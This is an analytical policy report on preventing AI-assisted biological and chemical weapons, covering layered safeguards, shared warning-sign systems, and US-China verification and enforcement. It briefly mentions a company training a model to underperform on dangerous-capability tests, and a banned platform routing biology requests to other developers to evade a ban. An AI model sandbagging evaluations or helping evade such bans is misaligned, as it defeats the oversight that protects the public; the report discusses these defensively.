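Guerra, who led the work, told Axios that most of the dangerous thresholds in AI biology "have not yet been crossed" (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026)). RAND argues for starting now because some of the measures will take years to build. It also found that several would be ineffective if the United States acted alone.

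Layered barriers give less protection against a state, because one with its own laboratory and synthesiser and a downloaded model avoids several of them at once. If four independent barriers each stopped half of all attempts, only about 6% would get through (0.5⁴), but that calculation is far too optimistic for such a state. RAND allows for this in how it divides attackers, which explains why three of the nine measures concern what happens once an attack has begun. Gronvall similarly argues for more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural epidemic.

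Someone also has to test whether the layers work. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is a natural candidate, since it will have access to closed models and needs no permission to test open ones. However, OpenAI and Anthropic may supply most of its funding, which would create an unusual conflict of interest when it evaluates their open-weight competitors' models. Publishing its methods, but not its dangerous test questions, would help address suspicion of bias.

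### Pooling warning signs

RAND's last measure is a shared system that could recognise a pattern in events that look harmless separately. It addresses a weakness in all the other measures, where each company sees only its own customers. When Anthropic banned a platform that gave scientists hidden access to its models, the platform's operator sent biology requests to other developers. A DNA supplier would not know about the ban, and a cloud laboratory would not know about the DNA order.

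Parts of such a system exist. Sharing information is one of the three tasks of the AI developers' Frontier Model Forum. The new American policy sends flagged DNA orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. But the forum does not include DNA suppliers or cloud laboratories, and reports go only one way, to the FBI.

The main objection is privacy, because a scientist's questions and orders can reveal unpublished ideas or a company's plans. Under a shared system, a false alarm at one firm could lead other firms to turn the same person away, perhaps without explanation.

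An invented example shows the benefit and the danger of combining flags from AI companies and DNA suppliers. Suppose AI companies have flagged 99 people with weapons in mind and 10,000 innocent people, and DNA suppliers independently flag half of the first group and 0.1% of the second. About 50 dangerous people and 10 innocent ones would then have both flags, so about 83% of the people flagged twice would be dangerous. But the two signals are unlikely to be independent. A virologist who studies a dangerous virus may be flagged by both for the same innocent reason. If DNA suppliers flagged 20% of the innocent group, 2,000 innocent people would have both flags, and only about 2% of the people flagged twice would be dangerous.

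Pooling is therefore worthwhile only if people review each case before sharing it and include what they learned about the customer's purpose in the shared record. A fair system would also delete old flags and let people challenge them. Encryption can reduce how much the companies reveal. SecureDNA, a free screening service, already checks DNA orders without learning their sequences, and companies could compare scrambled customer identities in a similar way, so that each learned only the matches.

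They would still need to agree on who runs the system. An American agency could compel American firms to take part, but Chinese developers would be very unlikely to send it their customers' names, and Anthropic and Alibaba are already in open dispute. The system would also miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine, because AI companies would have nothing to report. No agreement between those companies could change this, so the first warning might come from a DNA supplier or a cloud laboratory.

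## How states could verify one another's companies

An American agency could make AI companies in the United States pool their warning signs, and a Chinese agency could do the same in China. But neither government would have much reason to believe the other's reports, because each wants its own companies to lead.

A government needs evidence that doesn't depend on its rival's honesty if it is to be reassured. The usual proposal is a two-tier system in which each state licenses and inspects its own companies, while an international body checks how well the state does this and inspects a sample of sites itself. Similarly, the IAEA starts from a national authority's accounts but must be able to confirm them independently.

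Brazil and Argentina both ran enrichment programmes outside IAEA inspection, and each worried about the other's intentions. In 1991 they created a joint agency that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian nuclear plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, and the IAEA also inspects both countries. This is probably the closest precedent for rivals checking each other's industry, but the two governments had already spent years building trust.

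### One American and one Chinese developer

Suppose the United States and China agreed that no company may release a model that gives beginners serious help with a biological weapon. The American company in this example sells access to a closed model, as Anthropic does, and the Chinese company publishes its model's weights, as Moonshot AI does.

| | American developer, closed model | Chinese developer, open weights |
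|---|---|---|
| The company declares | Every version in use, including internal ones; test results with filters on and off; its chips | Every version it plans to publish; results of attempts to retrain them for dangerous biology; its chips, including any it rents abroad |
| Its own government sees | The models, records and a sample of flagged conversations | The models, training data and decisions about release |
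| The international body sees | Hashes of the models; results of the tests it repeats; national inspection reports with secrets removed | The same before publication, then the model itself |
| The rival government sees | How many models the body checked and which doubts it could not settle | The same before publication, then the model itself |
| Stays hidden | Weights, training methods, customers' names | Training methods and data; unpublished weights |

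American officials could test the Chinese model freely after its release, but by then it would be too late to fix a problem, so they would care most about the checks made before release. China could never examine the American model freely.

Each government would also suspect the other's inspectors of leniency, so the international body would repeat a random sample of each national authority's tests. It would need a place to do this that both sides are confident will not leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart (2024) call a "mutually trusted data center" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Most of the methods they reviewed need years of research before they can be used. However, they point out that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, since inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately. They also warn that the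 science of testing models is immature. The two governments could therefore agree that the right model was tested and still disagree about what its score meant.

Amodo (2026), in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, suggests checking only a few narrow claims, for example that the model in service is the one that passed certain tests. The company being checked would not have to reveal its weights, its customers' data or unrelated details of its data centres. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but narrow claims would suit two governments that distrust each other.

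Export controls would make the Chinese company's declaration harder to trust. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on advanced chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A company that got around those limits would incriminate itself by declaring the chips honestly. The United States might have to promise not to use declarations to enforce its export controls, and Congress would probably dislike that.

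### Proposals for an international body

The best-known proposal, which OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023, is an agency modelled on the IAEA for the most powerful AI systems. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) develops this idea in stages. Government testing institutes would first evaluate models and agree on common rules. An international agency would then monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres. States could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their national systems.

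Belfield argues for using chips as the incentive because few companies can make them. Many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of nuclear-related equipment under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He admits his proposals would be much less compelling if training advanced AI stopped depending on huge concentrations of chips.

The incentive also has less effect on a country that makes its own chips. In November 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the best Nvidia chips available to them under licence, because China was developing alternatives, though he thought these were probably many years behind. Even so, the threat of losing access is weaker than it was in 2024, and nobody could use it against the United States, which controls much of the supply.

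Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international organisation certify each state's whole system of AI regulation instead of individual companies. Their model was the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how governments supervise airlines. Certified states would refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified states or to import goods that relied on those states' AI. The auditors would not have to enter a company, so its secrets would be safer. But a regulator can have good laws and plenty of staff and still be lenient with the country's leading company. The auditors would be unlikely to discover this unless they repeated some of the regulator's inspections.

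Trager also helped lead *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative of which agreements states could verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that companies could spread training over many small data centres and that better methods would quickly reduce the computation needed. They concluded that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a common project, but could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute. They thought those rules could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort, if states installed special hardware in data centres and built one data centre that all of them had verified.

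This result is encouraging for limits on large training runs. It is less helpful for CBRN, because a rule about computation would not cover a small biological model, and this problem will get worse if methods improve as the study assumes.

A formal channel between AI developers and the OPCW would be much less ambitious. Developers could use it to start meeting Sofi's demand that they submit their CBRN tests to outside experts, beginning with chemical weapons. The OPCW already protects confidential information it receives from industry, and both the United States and China are members. Companies could report chemical test results and learn which abilities worry the specialists. But because they would choose what to report, the channel would do more to improve the tests than to verify them.

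Certification combined with repeated tests seems the most workable of these designs for CBRN. It leaves most of the secret material with the company's own government, and it gives the other government some evidence that did not come from its rival.

### Judging a state from many sources

Inspectors cannot sample models that nobody has declared. The IAEA has the same difficulty with secret nuclear work, so it evaluates the state as a whole as well as its declared sites. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) explains that the agency compares what the state reports with what inspectors collect and with other information, such as news, scientific papers and material from other governments. A state that lies must keep its story consistent with all of these sources. The agency draws a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

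The agency's software gathers public documents twice a day, labels them by country and facility, and predicts which ones matter. Analysts confirm or discard each item by hand, which takes them between five minutes and an hour a day. Krawec examined 24 of the agency's tools and rated a similar database for monitoring AI among the most feasible, because independent researchers could build it from public sources without any government's consent. She rated mandatory lists of data centre hardware much less feasible, because an international body would need the power to demand them.

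Suppose a developer declares 50,000 chips, but trade records suggest it bought 70,000. Satellite pictures show a new building with more cooling equipment than the declared chips need, and several virologists who joined the company have stopped publishing. Each clue could have an innocent explanation. For example, the company may have resold the chips or hired the virologists to improve its biological filters. Together, though, the clues would justify a request to visit the building.

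The method is therefore promising for detecting large undeclared projects, but it would probably miss a small biological model. Training one requires few chips and no new building, and AI companies leave so much of their research unpublished that an analyst can infer little from a lack of publications.

Information from other governments can also be false. Before the Iraq war in 2003, the IAEA received documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger, and its staff found they were forged. An AI inspectorate would receive many accusations from the US and Chinese governments about each other's companies, and would need enough expertise to reject the false ones.

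AI may also help states hide weapons work. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model the contest in nuclear weapons as

*relative advantage = ability to conceal − ability to detect*

The model starts concealment at 20 and detection at 50, a difference of −30, so detection begins well ahead. In its scenarios, AI improves concealment continuously, while detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. The values are assumptions, and the model alone is not a forecast. But the pattern of jumps fits the historical record, since states strengthened the IAEA's powers only after its inspectors had missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

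### The case against inspection

In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Yanliang Pan and Daihan Cheng (2025) argue that the nuclear model is the wrong one for AI. They wrote soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong, cheap model that people could run on their own machines. In their view, its release ended any hope of detecting misuse, enforcing a model's refusals or verifying what people used it for. They add that the IAEA has neither a mandate to monitor AI models nor the capacity to keep up with them.

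One proposal is to treat the danger of AI-enabled proliferation as an externality like pollution, a cost that neither the producer nor the customer pays. Governments would tax AI products according to how much they could contribute to CBRN weapons, so developers would have a financial reason to add protections or restrict access. Companies could offset part of the tax by helping to prevent proliferation, for example by building tools that detect illegal trade. Governments would reward responsible companies with tax credits and easier access to chips, and would impose tariffs or export controls on countries and firms that neglected the risks.

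The argument for a tax has strengths. Inspectors can't find every private copy of a model, and a small group would be most likely to use one of those copies. A tax also gives the developer, who knows the model best, a reason to keep improving the model's protections after meeting the minimum standard. The revenue could pay for inspectors, vaccines or the screening of DNA orders.

But the argument applies only after a model is published. Inspectors could still check it before release, and the most capable closed models stay on company servers. Pan himself later contributed to the Oxford Martin study, which describes data-centre regulation as verifiable within a few years, though its contributors did not necessarily agree with every claim.

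The tax would depend on inspection. Officials would have to measure how much a model could contribute to CBRN risks, which requires access to the model, difficult test questions and some assurance that the company had not trained the model to do badly. Pan and Cheng acknowledge that these risks may be impossible to quantify precisely.

In a hypothetical example, if a model raised the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, the expected cost would be $100 million a year. If the increase were 0.1 points, the cost would be $1 billion. Nobody can measure the chance that precisely. The results of the best laboratory trial were consistent with AI either reducing a novice's success or more than doubling it, so officials could not tell from that trial whether the tax should be above zero.

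A tax suits carbon better than AI because each tonne of carbon does about the same harm wherever it comes from, and setting the price slightly wrong does limited damage. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that fixed limits tend to work better than prices when harm rises steeply, as it would if a single AI release helped someone start an epidemic. Offsets fit AI even less well. A tree can absorb a tonne of carbon that a factory emitted, but a better camera at a nuclear plant does not make a published biological model less dangerous.

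Open-weight models, which motivated the proposal, would also be the hardest to tax. A developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from most users, and someone who runs a copy at home makes no payment that could be taxed. Governments could charge the developer before it releases the weights, but they would then have to test the model at the same point as an inspector would.

The proposed club of countries is more useful. It resembles the trade incentives that Belfield and Trager want, and it could reward a state for admitting inspectors. A moderate tax would be a reasonable way to pay for that system, but it is a poor substitute for deciding that some models should not be released.

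### What Resolution 1540 already requires

Pan and Cheng see a legal basis for their scheme in UN Security Council Resolution 1540. The Council adopted it in April 2004, a few months after the world learned that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The resolution binds every state, including those outside the weapons treaties. Under it, governments "shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that stop non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or from helping others to do so. Pan and Cheng also apply it to radiological weapons, which the resolution does not name.

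The laws that the resolution requires would clearly cover a person who knowingly used an AI model to help a terrorist build a biological weapon, just as they would cover a chemist who gave the same help. It is harder to say whether they would cover a company whose customer misused its model without the company's knowledge, because an accomplice normally has to know something about the crime.

The resolution also requires controls on related materials. These include technology that could be used to design these weapons, but only if it is covered by relevant treaties and international arrangements or is on a state's own control list. Some AI models seem capable of such use, and a government could bring them under the resolution by listing them, as the United States did with some closed models' weights in 2025, though nothing clearly obliges it to do so.

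Pan and Cheng want states to affirm that the resolution extends to AI. Such a statement would be useful because it would give governments a reason to review their laws without negotiating a new treaty. It would not provide verification, because the committee that oversees the resolution reads states' reports and helps them draft laws but has no inspectors. A more precise duty would probably require another resolution, which China or the United States could veto.

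### Military and intelligence work

Governments will want to exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies from any inspection. An exemption based on the customer would be dangerous, because a company could shield a project it wanted to hide from inspectors by finding a military sponsor.

Older treaties offer two better models. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no general military exemption. A state may make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals to test its gas masks and medicines, but it must declare the laboratory and let inspectors in. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for uses such as submarine reactors, but the state must keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition.

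An AI agreement could adapt the nuclear rule by letting a developer keep a military customer's activities secret while still declaring how many chips the work uses. That would limit how much large-scale training a state could hide. It would do little about specialised models, because ten thousand exempt chips could train about 3,000 models like Evo 1 in 90 days.

The chemical rule would therefore be better for biology. A defence laboratory that uses an unfiltered model to develop vaccines would declare the project and answer inspectors' questions under managed access. States would resist this, as they did during the biological talks of the 1990s. Even if the laboratory were exempt from inspection, the ban on biological weapons would still apply to it.

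Harack and colleagues tried to account for secrecy by assuming that states would use AI for sensitive military work and that a treaty might have to cover that work. They still expect that five years of effort would allow only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons, because such weapons are mobile and governments closely guard details about them.

### When somebody breaks the rule

Iran's secret nuclear sites were exposed in 2002, but the IAEA's board did not find Iran in breach until 2005, and the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. Open-weight models trail closed ones by less than a year, so the capability involved in an AI violation could be copied around the world long before a response that slow.

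After the 2015 agreement broke down, the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined later that month. The attacks left inspectors knowing less about Iran's nuclear program, because Iran then cut back its cooperation with them. UN sanctions returned in September.

OPCW investigators concluded in 2020 that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons in 2017. Russia and China had already vetoed UN sanctions over such attacks in 2017. In April 2021, the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote. This was the first time they had suspended a member's rights, and it did not make the Assad government give up its hidden weapons.

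Neither route would work against the leading AI powers, because the United States and China can each veto Security Council action. They would probably respond to each other directly, as Washington and Moscow did under the New START nuclear treaty. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, and that the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both sides said they would keep to the warhead limits, but neither could inspect the other to confirm it. Ending access is an easy penalty to impose, but it also cuts off the evidence the penalised state might later need to show that it complies.

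Governments have more ways to respond when the violator is a company. The company's own state can fine it, withdraw its licence or stop a release. Other states can exclude its products from their markets or refuse to sell it chips. A Chinese market ban would have little effect on the leading American developers, since most of them don't offer their models in China. China could restrict exports of rare earths instead, but then a dispute about one company's biological tests would become part of the wider trade conflict.

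The worst case is a state that breaks the rule through a company and denies knowing about it. After A. Q. Khan confessed in 2004 to spreading nuclear weapons technology, Pakistan's president pardoned him and the government refused to let foreign investigators question him, so outsiders could not establish how much the government had known.

Under general international law, a company's act counts as the state's if the company followed the state's instructions or acted under its direction or control. Such instructions or control are difficult to prove. An AI agreement could avoid the need to prove them by making each state responsible for licensing and inspecting its developers. Other governments would then have to show only that the state had failed to license or inspect a developer, not that it had directed the developer's actions.

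The agreement should also set a deadline for states to respond when inspectors find an undeclared model. A state might have 30 days to secure the model, admit the international body and let it interview the company's staff. A government that the company had deceived would have good reason to cooperate. A refusal would justify suspending the state's certification, though it would not prove that the government was behind the violation.

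### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have no agreement to verify each other's AI companies, but they have begun to talk. In September 2026, Bessent told Curi and Caputo that he expected the discussions to cover both open- and closed-weight models (*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, 2026). An agreement limited to closed models would leave out most of China's best-known developers. China's foreign ministry, meanwhile, resisted American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering".

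After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two statements. They are almost identical, except that the Americans say "super intelligence" and the Chinese say "AI". The passages on AI don't mention CBRN weapons, inspections or companies.

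On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange is the part of the dialogue closest to verification. American and Chinese testers could compare how they measure biological uplift without revealing a model or a dangerous test question. They would need a common method before either side could interpret the other's results.

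Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not stop a company's model from helping somebody make a weapon.

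On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. In Shenzhen he had rejected any global regulation of the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine. The two positions are compatible if he wants an arrangement between the two governments alone. It could work like the mutual inspections between Brazil and Argentina, but without an outside body to settle disputes.

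By late November, the talks had produced no announced commitment on CBRN. Either government could use the incident channel to warn the other of a biological risk, such as a hidden platform that gives scientists access to several companies' models. Neither has said it would, and the government sending the warning would decide what to disclose.
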